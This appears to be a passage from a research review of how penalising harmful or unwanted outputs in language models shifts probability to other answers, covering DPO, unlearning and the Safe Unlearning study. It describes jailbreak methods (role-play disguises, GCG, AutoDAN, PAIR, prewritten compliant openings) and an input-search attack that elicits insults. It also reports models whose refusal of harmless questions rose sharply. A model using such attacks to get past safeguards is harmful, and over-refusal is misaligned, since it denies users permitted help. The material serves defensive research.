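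Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The answers came from existing datasets rather than from the models being trained. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rewordings of both became less likely. To find where the probability went, they recorded the model's most probable token at every position in each preferred answer. The total log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The most probable tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and the researchers suggest that this concentration of probability helps explain why models trained with DPO repeat themselves.

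Their remedy is to include the rejected answers in the ordinary training that precedes DPO. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the standard model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3.

### Answers that share parameters

In a real model, training that changes one answer's score also changes the scores of other answers. Ren and Sutherland describe an update's effect on an observed answer as the product of three factors: the push from the loss, the similarity between the trained answer and the observed one, and the rescaling that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Similarity here means the degree to which the two answers' scores depend on the parameters in the same way.

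This can help the repair, because a penalty on one insult also lowers the scores of its rewordings if they are similar enough. If four fifths of any push on one harmful answer's score carried over to the other in the first example, the original answer's score would fall by 0.14 instead of 0.30, and the rewording's score would fall by 0.04 instead of rising by 0.20. After one step, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.02, and the refusal would have received about half of the displaced probability.

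Experiments confirm that the probabilities of similar answers change together. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, rewordings of the rejected answers lost probability more slowly than the rejected answers themselves, but faster than rewordings of the preferred ones. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured the effect of a single DPO step on one pair and found that answers similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely, while unrelated answers hardly changed in probability.

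Training therefore pushes the probability of a rewording both down, because it resembles the penalised answer, and up, because the model was already likely to produce it. Similarity can also shift probability to answers that nobody intended to encourage.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied what happens when preference training makes the preferred answer less likely, which the DPO loss permits as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. They call this likelihood displacement. Some later papers, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, use the term interchangeably with the squeezing effect, but it helps to distinguish the observed fall in the preferred answer's probability (displacement) from one explanation of it (squeezing).

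In their simplest test, the researchers gave the model one statement, to which it had to respond with a single word of agreement or disagreement. They chose the preferred and rejected words. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

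Razin and colleagues trace this to the way a model computes its scores. Each token has a list of numbers, or vector, and the model computes another vector for the text so far. A token's score is the inner product of the two, which is large when they point the same way. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" shifts the text's vector along the difference between the two words' vectors. The negative meaning they share largely cancels out of that difference, and the remainder may point away from both words and towards "Yes". This is a serious exception to the third premise, because the gain in probability does not simply follow the model's earlier preferences.

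Their larger safety experiment used chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B and unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to harmful answers, and a separate scoring model chose between two answers of the same kind. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell similarly on requests kept out of training.

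This happened because of how the training pairs were made up. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs the training favoured one refusal over another. The training penalised the model's own completions, but most of them were harmless, so the result is better evidence about the risk of penalising good answers than about the effect of penalising harmful ones.

The researchers' remedy is to filter the training data. For each answer, they add up the vectors that the model computes at every position. With H₊ as the total for the preferred answer and H₋ as the total for the rejected one, the score of a pair is

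⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²,

the inner product of the two totals minus the squared length of the first. A high score means that the model represents the two answers alike. On a general preference dataset, pairs with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred answers, while a simple count of differing words predicted nothing useful. For the safety data, Razin and colleagues corrected the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again.

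Later work has added other remedies for DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss and reports smaller falls in the probability of preferred answers on Llama 3 8B and a small Qwen model. The cause of the falls is still disputed. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists proposed explanations including similar answer pairs, the earlier fine-tuning, limited model capacity and squeezing, and considers similar pairs a likely main contributor.

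### Penalties without a better answer

DPO always includes a preferred answer, so none of these experiments isolates the effect of the penalty. The closest test is in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used gradient ascent and NPO to make models forget facts about invented authors. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the penalised answers were harmless, and the models had learned them through fine-tuning.

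One question was about the language an author wrote her books in, and the recorded answer was that she typically wrote in English to reach a global audience. NPO lowered the measured probability of that answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English." The model still gave the fact, although the usual measures of wording indicated that it was gone.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether this was typical by collecting many answers from the original model and sorting them by likelihood. The most likely group was also the closest in meaning to the penalised answers. Both penalties at first made this group more likely. It stayed more likely under NPO, but under gradient ascent it later collapsed along with the rest of the model's output.

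This seems to conflict with Ren and Sutherland's finding that rewordings became less likely, but the two studies used different kinds of rewordings. Ren and Sutherland had ChatGPT write many of theirs, in phrasings that may have been unlikely for the models being trained, while Li, Wang and colleagues drew theirs from the model itself. The rewordings that become more likely are probably the ones the model was already likely to produce, which are also the ones users would see.

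*ReLearn* (2025) reports a similar sequence at the token level. In Llama 2, suppressing the most likely token raised the probability of the second most likely, which could also be sensitive, and further gradient ascent spread the probability over random tokens. Gemma had no strong second candidate, so random tokens became more likely from the start.

The removed probability can also go to good answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The models wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training lowered the likelihood of the wrong ones without using the correct ones as targets. Accuracy rose, and one of the models, Qwen3-4B, solved 94.0% of the test problems at the first attempt with its long reasoning mode off, close to the 94.5% it achieved with that mode on.

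This is the best evidence that penalising a model's own bad outputs can work without a replacement output. However, the effect depends on which other outputs are likely. Here, correct solutions already had fairly high probability, so they became more likely when wrong ones became less likely. *ExPO* (2025) argues that a penalty alone is ineffective without this condition. On a harmful request, the next most likely output may be another harmful answer. The mathematical result is also disputed, since *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on wrong solutions alone damaged reasoning, and that the damage grew as training continued.

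Sampling from the current model doesn't prevent displacement either. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines a reinforcement learning method that samples several solutions per problem, rewards the correct ones and penalises the rest. For each problem, the researchers updated the model once, measured how the likelihood of its correct solutions changed, and then reset the model. Some correct solutions became only slightly more likely, and others became less likely. Without the penalties, the likelihood of many of these solutions rose several times as much.

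The wrong solutions that caused this were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, so the penalty also fell on steps that correct solutions share. Removing all penalties lowered average performance by 1.3%, so Deng and colleagues weakened the penalty only on the tokens that most harmed correct solutions. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports the same problem in models that use search tools. In its analysis, the damage is greater when the wrong answer is already unlikely or closely resembles a correct one.

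The DeepMind chatbot's reply that moved from compliments to an insult has a similar structure, so penalizing the whole reply could make entirely friendly replies less likely.

### Steering the displaced probability

A developer can penalise several harmful answers to the same input instead of one. In the four-answer example, removing both harmful answers and keeping the ratio between the other two gives the refusal a probability of 0.80 and the nonsense 0.20. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this idea by sampling answers that the model was confident in and penalising them along with the recorded one. Their score combined forgetting and retained ability. When Llama 3.1 8B had to forget 5% of the invented authors, their method scored 0.60 and NPO scored 0.53, while a model that had never learned about those authors scored 0.62. When it had to forget 10%, their method scored 0.64 and NPO scored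 0.63.

The method depends on the samples including the harmful answers that matter. An answer with a probability of 0.20 will be absent from ten samples about 11% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.01 about 90% of the time. *ANCORA* (2026) argues that a model penalised on a few samples learns to avoid those particular outputs rather than bad outputs in general.

Before penalising a model's samples for a harmful request, a person or classifier must sort them, because some may be refusals. Penalising refusals would repeat the mistake in Razin and colleagues' safety data. Li, Wang and colleagues did not need this step when training a model to forget facts. They could penalise every confident answer, since all of them were about something the model was supposed to forget.

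Repeating the sampling during training makes it easier to find outputs that have gained probability. In the example, the rewording rises from one answer in five to two in three once the original is gone, so a second round of sampling would find it quickly. *BroRL* (2025) gives a related reason for drawing more samples per problem in reinforcement learning, which is that unsampled answers then have less influence on where the probability goes. But if the classifier consistently misses one kind of harm, every round penalises the alternatives, and that kind can become more likely.

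A refusal target addresses the second premise by providing a replacement answer. Suppose each gradient-ascent step on the original answer is paired with an equally strong step of ordinary training on the refusal. The original's score falls by 1 and the refusal's rises by 1. The pushes on the other two answers cancel, which removes the advantage that gradient ascent gave to the rewording. After one step the probabilities are about 0.37 for the original, 0.29 for the rewording, 0.31 for the refusal and 0.03 for nonsense. The rewording still gains at first, but after five steps the refusal has 0.98, compared with 0.06 under gradient ascent alone.

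Ordinary training on the refusal would also work alone in this example, because it lowers the score of every other answer, including harmful ones that no test has found. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) similarly argues for combining gradient ascent with training on safe answers, because the safe answers can partly redirect the ascent.

The preferred answer must differ clearly from the penalised one. Razin and colleagues found that adding ordinary training on the preferred answers prevented the fall in refusals, but that filtering out pairs with similar answers raised refusals more. A harmful answer and a refusal are usually distinct by their measure, so this condition should be easy to meet.

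Ensuring that a refusal is the right answer is harder. Training the DeepMind chatbot to decline the innocent questions that led to offensive answers would replace those answers with over-refusal. For these questions, someone would have to supply good answers as training targets.

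## Nearby inputs: what the term covers and the first experiments

A developer penalises a recorded reply in order to improve conversations that no test has recorded. Researchers call this generalisation, but the word covers at least five situations, and a model can improve in one without improving in the others. Suppose a user asked a chatbot, "Do you like talking to me?", and the chatbot replied, "Not really, you're boring." After training on this failure, the developer could test any of these inputs:

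| Kind of input | Example | Change wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample on the same input | "Do you like talking to me?", asked again | No insult in any wording |
| Paraphrase | "Are you enjoying our chat?" | No insult |
| Same request in disguise | "You are a pirate captain. Do you like talking to me?" | A pirate's answer without the insult |
| Different request of the same kind | "What do you think of my poem?" | An honest opinion without an insult |
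| Harmless look-alike | "How do I politely stop talking to someone boring?" | None: the advice should stay as good as before |

The developer trained on the repeated question, so it isn't strictly a nearby input. It still tests something new, because the penalty acted on one reply and the model may now produce another. For example, Li, Wang and colleagues found that after NPO suppressed a sentence about an author's language, the model gave the same fact in a shorter sentence.

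The look-alike limits how far the effect should spread. A chatbot that answered every question with "I can't discuss that" would never insult anyone, but it wouldn't help a person stuck in a dull conversation. A refusal is wrong in every row of this example, but if the recorded failure were instead an answer to a request for dangerous instructions, a refusal would be right in every row except the look-alike.

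### The first test on insults

He and Glass tested whether a penalty on some insults also makes other insults less likely. Their models were small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a message word by word. Each had one hidden layer of 600 units, took in at most 15 words and replied with at most 20. They trained a separate model on each of three collections: Ubuntu (technical support chats), Switchboard (transcribed telephone calls) and OpenSubtitles (film dialogue). People in the chats and calls are mostly friendly, while film characters often insult each other.

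The researchers wrote the insults themselves, 500 for training and 500 for testing. No sentence was on both lists, but many test insults were close variants of training insults. For example, "You are stupid" was on the training list and "you are so stupid" was on the test list.

For each insult, the researchers looked for an input with a search method from their earlier paper, He and Glass (2018), *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*:

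1. Start with a random string of words as the input.
2. At one position, use the gradient to pick the 100 replacement words that look most likely to make the insult more probable. Try each of them and keep the best.
3. Do the same at every other position, and go through the whole input up to five times.
4. Repeat the search from five different starting points and keep the best input found.

An insult counted as a "hit" if the search found an input for which the model gave every word of the insult at least a threshold probability. The researchers set this threshold at the model's average probability for the words of ordinary replies. They required only that the average over an insult's words reach the threshold on Switchboard, where few insults passed the first test. For the Ubuntu model, the search found that the input "i know about photoshop i use skype too but i can't buy it" made "you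 have no money" a hit.

For each hit, the program alternated penalty updates with ordinary ones until the insult no longer counted as a hit. It went through the training list 20 times and searched for new inputs each time. The ordinary updates had a tenth of the penalty's weight on Ubuntu and equal weight on the other two collections.

The table shows the share of insults for which the search found a hit. For the last two columns, the researchers added automatic paraphrases of the training insults to the training list, and the training figures cover this larger list.

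| Collection and list | Before | After training on 500 insults | With 500 paraphrases added | With 2,000 paraphrases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, training | 16.4% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Ubuntu, test | 12.6% | 2% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Switchboard, training | 27.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Switchboard, test | 27.6% | 13.4% | 5% | 2.6% |
| OpenSubtitles, training | 40.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
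| OpenSubtitles, test | 36.6% | 12.2% | 7% | 6% |

On Ubuntu, the number of test insults with a hit fell from 63 to 10. On Switchboard it fell from 138 to 67, a much weaker effect than on the training list, where the number fell from 139 to 19.

The 2018 paper notes that the search usually finds ungrammatical inputs, which real users are unlikely to type. He and Glass therefore repeated the experiment with a search that also required a separate language model to rate the input about as probable as an ordinary sentence. Hits were rarer even before training, but the test rates still fell after it: from 5.2% to 1.4% on Ubuntu, from 21% to 9.4% on Switchboard and from 13.6% to 6.6% on OpenSubtitles.

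Paraphrases lowered the test rate further at every step, in all three collections and with both kinds of search. A small model trained on pairs of sentences with similar meanings generated them, and some were poor. For instance, it turned "i will kill you" into "i'll kill myself". The gain may have come from the added variety or from the larger number of insults that could trigger updates. He and Glass did not test a longer run on the original 500 for comparison.

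### What the hit rates measure

This experiment does not match any row of the table of nearby inputs. Its held-out items were new insults, and it used a search to choose an input for each one. A developer who has identified a failure starts from a particular input and wants to know how the model will now respond to similar ones.

The result on the training insults is better evidence about new inputs than the result on the test insults. The search could choose almost any string of words, a far wider range than paraphrases of one question, and the 0% rate on Ubuntu means it found no input that made any of the 500 insults a hit. However, each training pass began with a new search, so the training had already penalised each insult on many inputs. A developer who penalises each failure only on its recorded input should expect less improvement on new inputs.

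A penalty that applies to every input also suits insults better than other failures, such as giving a suicide hotline number when it isn't needed. "You are stupid" is almost never the right answer to a question, but a hotline number sometimes is.

The fall on the test list may be largely due to words it shares with the training list. He and Glass found that training made almost every word of the malicious sentences less likely. If "stupid" becomes improbable, "you are so stupid" stops being a hit, whether or not the model has become less insulting in other ways. So many test sentences reuse the training vocabulary that the results can't rule this out. An insult without abusive words, such as "my toaster gives better advice", would have been a harder test.

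A hit also doesn't mean that a user would ever see the insult. The Ubuntu threshold was about 0.017 per word, so "you are stupid", counted as three words and an end-of-sentence token, could be a hit with a likelihood of about one in 12 million. The 2018 paper found very few insults that the model would produce under greedy decoding, whereas the DeepMind chatbot had actually given its recorded replies.

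The threshold also hides the size of each change. If a word's probability falls from 0.018 to 0.016, a hit becomes a miss, though the insult is almost as likely as before. This matters most for the training list, because the researchers stopped the updates once an insult fell below the same threshold they later used to measure success.

Within those limits, the experiment is fair evidence that penalising one sentence also makes close variants less likely. The rewordings that became more likely in other experiments were ones the model was already likely to produce, whereas the insults tested here were written by people.

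Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, came closer to what the DeepMind researchers proposed. They trained a 400-million-parameter chatbot on human-written comments labelled as toxic or acceptable. They then had it reply to the training prompts, labelled its replies with a classifier, added them to the data and trained again. For each unwanted token, their penalty samples an alternative from the model's own top predictions and compares the two scores:

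log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺)),

where s⁻ is the score of the unwanted token and s⁺ that of the alternative. The loss is small once the alternative scores well above the unwanted token.

The researchers measured how often the chatbot replied safely to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. These comments are real inputs that did not have to be searched for, and they count as different requests of the same kind. One round of training beat most of the alternatives they tried, including methods that filter or steer the output, and the round that included the chatbot's own replies did better still. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because every round also included ordinary training on acceptable replies.

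### Asking the same question again

Most later tests with reworded inputs concern facts that a model should forget. Facts are easier to detect than insults, since an answer either contains the fact or doesn't. The results may not carry over to harmful replies, where many different answers can be equally bad.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when someone asks the same question many times. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about invented authors, then used several methods to remove some of those facts. They drew 200 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would reveal the fact.

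| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 29% | 72% | 89% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 26% | 65% | 84% |
| NPO | 21% | 56% | 75% |
| Never trained on these facts | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| Repeated sampling and penalties | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

The model that had never seen the facts still produced 62% of them in 128 answers, presumably by guessing, compared with 75% for NPO. Much of the apparent leakage is therefore not left-over knowledge. Insults can't be discounted in this way, because an insult is just as rude if the model guessed it.

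Many evaluations miss this leakage because they use only greedy decoding. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that sampling sometimes picks the first token of the suppressed answer, and the model then completes the rest with high confidence. One would expect this if a penalty had lowered the probability of one early token and left the others almost unchanged.

The last row of the table shows their remedy. After some initial training, they sampled several answers to each question from the current model, added those that revealed the fact to the set of penalised answers, and trained again. Of these experiments, this is the closest to penalising a model's own recorded failures. On the invented authors, it reduced leakage to below the level of guessing without lowering the score on facts the model was supposed to keep. The benefit was smaller on questions about news articles, which they tested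 with a 7-billion-parameter model. With 16 answers per question, the overlap between the best one and the correct answer averaged 0.50, compared with 0.77 for NPO.

### Rewording the question

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, tested penalties on paraphrases. In one experiment they trained Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to forget what it knew about ten famous people. They asked it each question in its original wording and in nine paraphrases, and counted a fact as remembered if the model answered any of the paraphrases correctly.

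Before the penalty, the model answered 61% of the original questions correctly, or 74% by the stricter count. After NPO the figures were 24% and 42%, and after gradient ascent with a retain set they were 0% and 11.5%. The stricter count is higher even before training because it gives the model nine attempts instead of one, so each result should be compared with the same count before training. NPO removed 60% of the correct answers to the original questions and 43% of those under the stricter count. The effect therefore extends to new wordings, but testing only the original wording overstates it.

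The comparison with the untouched model also matters for harmful requests, because a paraphrase is not always a stronger attack. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) translated harmful requests into 60 languages and compared each main version with paraphrases. On one standard set of requests, paraphrases succeeded less often than the main version against six of seven leading models, but on another set, paraphrasing raised the success rate.

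Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on paraphrases helps and, unlike He and Glass, they controlled for the amount of training. They used 100 questions about five lesser-known historical events and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. One version trained on each question in its original wording for 60 passes. The other trained on the original and five paraphrases for ten passes, so both used the same number of examples. The strict count here also included tries with unrelated questions and answers placed before the question. By that count, the NPO model still answered 3% of the questions correctly without paraphrases and 6% with them. For gradient ascent with a retain set, the figures were 0% and 2%.

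So when the amount of training was equal, paraphrases did not improve forgetting with either of these two penalties. This makes it more likely that extra updates produced some of the gains in the insult experiment. The experiments differ, though, because He and Glass paraphrased the penalised replies and Singh and colleagues paraphrased the questions.

The result of a paraphrase test can also depend on the measure used. In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained with NPO to forget facts about invented authors. They used five types of prompt, including reworded questions and attempts to extract the answer. The model never gave the exact answer, but its replies had an average word overlap of 0.27 with the correct ones, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of partial recovery. This overlap is weak evidence that the model retained any of the facts. Right and wrong answers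 to a question share many ordinary words, and a model that had never learned the facts scored 0.39 for overlap on the original questions.

### Disguises and look-alikes

Forgetting seems to weaken as an input moves further from the trained wording. *OFMU* (2025) tested NPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with three versions of each question about invented authors. The forgetting score (higher is better) was 0.41 on paraphrases, 0.34 on questions that needed two or three steps of reasoning, and 0.33 on questions in another language.

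A developer can separate a harmful request from its disguise. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined 540 harmful questions with 48 attack prompts, texts meant to get past a model's refusals. They adjusted a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot on a single disguised question, then tested it with either the question or the disguise changed. The training made a safe answer more likely but did not penalise the harmful one, so the results are only a guide to what a penalty might do.

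A simple fine-tuning method raised the share of safe replies to the trained input from 44% to 98%. The share rose from 47% to 97% for a different question in the same disguise, but only from 22% to 47% for the same question in a different disguise. The chatbot had apparently learned to react more to the disguise than to the request inside it. Wang and colleagues' own method, which changes only part of one layer, raised the share for new disguises to 77%. A developer who has found a failure with one attack prompt should therefore repeat the request in other disguises, because success on new questions in the old disguise is weak evidence of success in new disguises.

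Harmless look-alikes need a separate test, because these success rates don't measure damage to them. Singh and colleagues used held-out questions that the model was meant to keep answering, on subjects related to the five historical events. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 45% after NPO with paraphrases and to 14% after NPO without them. The version with paraphrases reworded the retain set as well as the forget set, so either change could explain the smaller drop.

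Their own method trains the model to reply "No idea" to the forgotten questions, and it lowered accuracy on the related questions only to 56%. In a separate check of 4,000 answers to related questions, 4.2% were refusals or repeated fragments of a refusal. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9% for questions close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

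## Reach to harmful requests the model was not trained on

A file of identified failures covers only a tiny share of possible harmful requests. If penalising a harmful answer affected only the request that prompted it, a developer would have to find every harmful request in advance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, tested whether penalising harmful answers to 100 requests also stops a model from answering 100 other requests. It largely did, even when the new requests were disguised. In one of their two main models, however, the same training raised the refusal rate for harmless questions that sound harmful from 4.0% to 29.6%.

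### The experiment

HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained on a random 100 of its 200 standard requests and tested on the other 100. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal with reasons, and an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refuses, wrote a harmful answer. The researchers checked all the answers by hand. Their retain set was 1,000 ordinary dialogues.

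They trained the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with a method they call Safe Unlearning, which combines three losses: NPO on the harmful answers, and the ordinary training loss on both the refusal targets and the retain set. Four passes through the data took about two hours on three GPUs.

A different model wrote the harmful answers, so they do not count as identified failures, but they were close to what Mistral and Llama might have written. Without the penalty, Mistral's perplexity on them was 1.96 and Llama's was 1.80, so a typical token had a probability of more than one half. Using answers to which a model assigns low probability would be riskier. *Confess What You Know* (2026), a study of how models forget facts about invented authors, reports that text a model has barely learned can still produce large gradients and damage abilities the model was meant to keep.

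The researchers sent each unseen request both plainly and in disguise. They used ten hand-written disguises, such as role play, and three programs that keep adjusting a disguise until it works on the model. In another attack, they wrote the opening words of a compliant answer and had the model continue from there. The training data contained no disguises. A classifier with a reported accuracy of about 94.5% decided which answers were harmful.

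### Results on the unseen requests

The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, on the 100 unseen requests. "Before" means a model fine-tuned only on the retain set, and "refusals" means a model trained on the refusal targets and the retain set without a penalty.

| Attack | Mistral: before | Refusals | Safe Unlearning | Llama: before | Refusals | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
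| None (plain request) | 67 | 34 | 1 | 25 | 17 | 0 |
| Hand-written disguises | 74.2 | 27.3 | 1.7 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 0.8 |
| Automatic search (AutoDAN) | 94 | 77 | 4 | 91 | 78 | 1 |
| Automatic search (GCG) | 87 | 84 | 5 | 73 | 68 | 4 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 73 | 65 | 26 | 80 | 69 | 15 |
| Prewritten opening | 92 | 85 | 0 | 87 | 88 | 0 |

The unseen requests succeeded only slightly more often than the trained ones. With hand-written disguises, the trained requests succeeded 1.5% of the time against Mistral and 0.1% against Llama. The effect also held in smaller and larger models. Safe Unlearning reduced the success rate of hand-written disguises from 43–46% to 0.6% or less in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

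General ability barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Mistral's score fell from 59.7 to 58.9 and Llama's from 67.8 to 67.4. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades conversations out of ten, Mistral went from 5.53 to 5.55 and Llama from 6.74 to 6.78. Without the retain set, the MT-Bench scores dropped to 4.13 for Mistral and 3.23 for Llama, although MMLU fell by only about one point more.

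The improvement may be smaller or less general than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning on harmless dialogues can weaken a chatbot's refusals, so the "before" models may have been less safe than the versions their makers released. The software also always chose the most likely token, so the test would miss harmful answers that appear only under repeated sampling. Reisizadeh and colleagues found suppressed facts that appeared only this way.

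Because the split was random, requests about weapons, fraud or hacking probably fell into both halves, so this mainly tests new requests for familiar kinds of harm. Testing the title's example, in which a model trained on theft stops explaining bombs, would require splitting the requests by kind of harm.

### What the penalty adds to the refusal target

Safe Unlearning also trains the model to refuse, so the refusal training alone could explain the results. The "refusals" columns are evidence against this, but the refusal-only training was weak. After it, Mistral still gave harmful answers to 25% of the plain requests it had been trained to refuse, and Llama to 16%. Longer or more varied refusal training might have closed part of the gap with Safe Unlearning.

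Better evidence comes from comparing two versions of DPO that used the same refusals and harmful answers but different values of β. A small β lets training make the harmful answers much less likely. The table shows Llama's results for these and the other methods. Perplexity is measured on harmful answers to the unseen requests, and over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model declined.

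| Training | Perplexity of harmful answers | Success of hand-written disguises | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set only | 1.71 | 67.8% | 4.0% |
| Refusals | 1.74 | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| DPO, large β | 2.2 | 24.1% | 8.8% |
| DPO, small β | 855,000 | 0.2% | 35.6% |
| Safe Unlearning | 589,000 | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| RMU | 33,700 | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 1,760,000 | 3.9% | 5.2% |

Lowering β from a large to a small value cut the success rate of disguised requests from 24.1% to 0.2%. The same change cut it from 7.7% to 0.4% on Mistral. This links the protection to how far the likelihood of the harmful answers falls, regardless of which loss lowers it. RMU and Circuit Breaker provide similar evidence, although they alter the model's internal representations of harmful text instead of penalising its likelihood.

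The attack with a prewritten opening helps separate the effects of the two ingredients. A refusal usually begins with the first words of the answer, so a model that has learned only to refuse may continue a compliant opening written by someone else. This attack succeeded on 85% of the requests with Mistral and 88% with Llama after refusal training, but never after Safe Unlearning. The penalty must therefore have lowered the probability of later parts of the harmful answers, not only the opening words.

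Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tried Safe Unlearning without the refusal targets. Both models then answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition, such as "useruseruser". The researchers report no attack success rates for this version, but such text is useless to an attacker. The penalty apparently stops the harmful answer, and the refusal target determines what the model writes instead.

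### Why other answers change too

The researchers' explanation has three parts:

1. A disguise changes the question much more than the answer, so a penalty on the answer works against many disguises.
2. Harmful answers to different requests share phrases and steps, so a penalty on one lowers the probability of parts of another.
3. The model represents harmful answers in similar ways internally, so a change to some of them carries over to the rest.

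The evidence for the claim about disguises is a set of plots of the vectors that the unmodified Llama model computes for each question. Plain harmful questions formed one group, and disguised versions formed others. This would explain why refusals learned on plain questions fail on disguised ones. The plots were made with t-SNE, a method that reduces vectors of thousands of numbers to two dimensions. It shows which points are neighbours but distorts the distances between groups, so the plots are weak evidence of how much a disguise changes the vectors.

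The evidence for shared phrases is more direct. A step involving a false ID appears in one harmful answer to a training request and one to a test request, and its probability fell to about two in ten million in both. Wording absent from the training answers also became less likely. In an unseen answer about hiring a killer, the probability of "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. The probability of "Here", which often opens a helpful answer, fell almost to zero at the start of an answer to an unseen harmful request but stayed at 0.93 at the start of an answer about business etiquette in Japan. These examples were selected, but the researchers checked by hand and found that most other harmful test answers followed the same pattern.

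Part of the overlap may be stylistic. The same uncensored model wrote both the harmful answers used for training and those used to measure probabilities on the unseen requests, so phrases it often uses could appear in both. This does not affect the attack success rates, which were measured on answers the trained models wrote themselves.

A second set of plots showed harmful answers in one group and harmless answers in another. However, the harmless answers were responses to harmless questions, so the groups could reflect subject matter as well as harm. The measurements show that the model represents harmful answers similarly and that many became less likely together. The claim that this similarity caused the penalty's effect to spread is an inference. A direct test would change the similarity, for example by removing shared steps from the training answers, and then repeat the training with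 the penalty.

The perplexities also give reason to doubt that "unlearning" is the right word. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that chose tokens uniformly at random would have a perplexity of about 128,000. After Safe Unlearning, the harmful answers to unseen requests had a perplexity of 589,000, although they were in ordinary English. A model that had only lost the facts would still predict the grammar and common words quite well. The perplexity shows that this model avoids the answers, but it is little evidence of whether the model still holds the facts in them.

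Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, supply the causal evidence that the plots lack. They deleted parameters instead of training with a penalty:

1. They collected harmful answers from versions of each model whose safeguards they had bypassed.
2. They estimated how much each parameter contributed to those answers by multiplying its value by the gradient of the ordinary loss.
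3. They set the most important ones to zero, except those that ordinary tasks also needed.

Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of attack. Removing parameters found from one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For example, removing those behind malware answers reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The researchers excluded requests that involved both kinds of harm being compared, so this experiment tests spread between kinds of harm more strictly than the random HarmBench split does.

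The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, so the shared parameters seem to support giving harmful answers more than the knowledge those answers contain. When Orgad and colleagues also disabled a model's refusals, it often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, much like a model trained with Safe Unlearning but without refusal targets.

Their results for Mistral 7B are harder to reconcile with the penalty experiment. With refusals disabled, they found no set of parameters in that model whose removal reduced harmful answers without a matching loss of ability, and they link this to its lack of explicit safety training. Yet Safe Unlearning generalized to untrained harmful requests about as well in Mistral as in Llama. Its effect in Mistral may depend more on the refusals the model learned at the same time. It is also possible that a penalty,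 which can adjust every parameter slightly, does not need a small separate set to act on.

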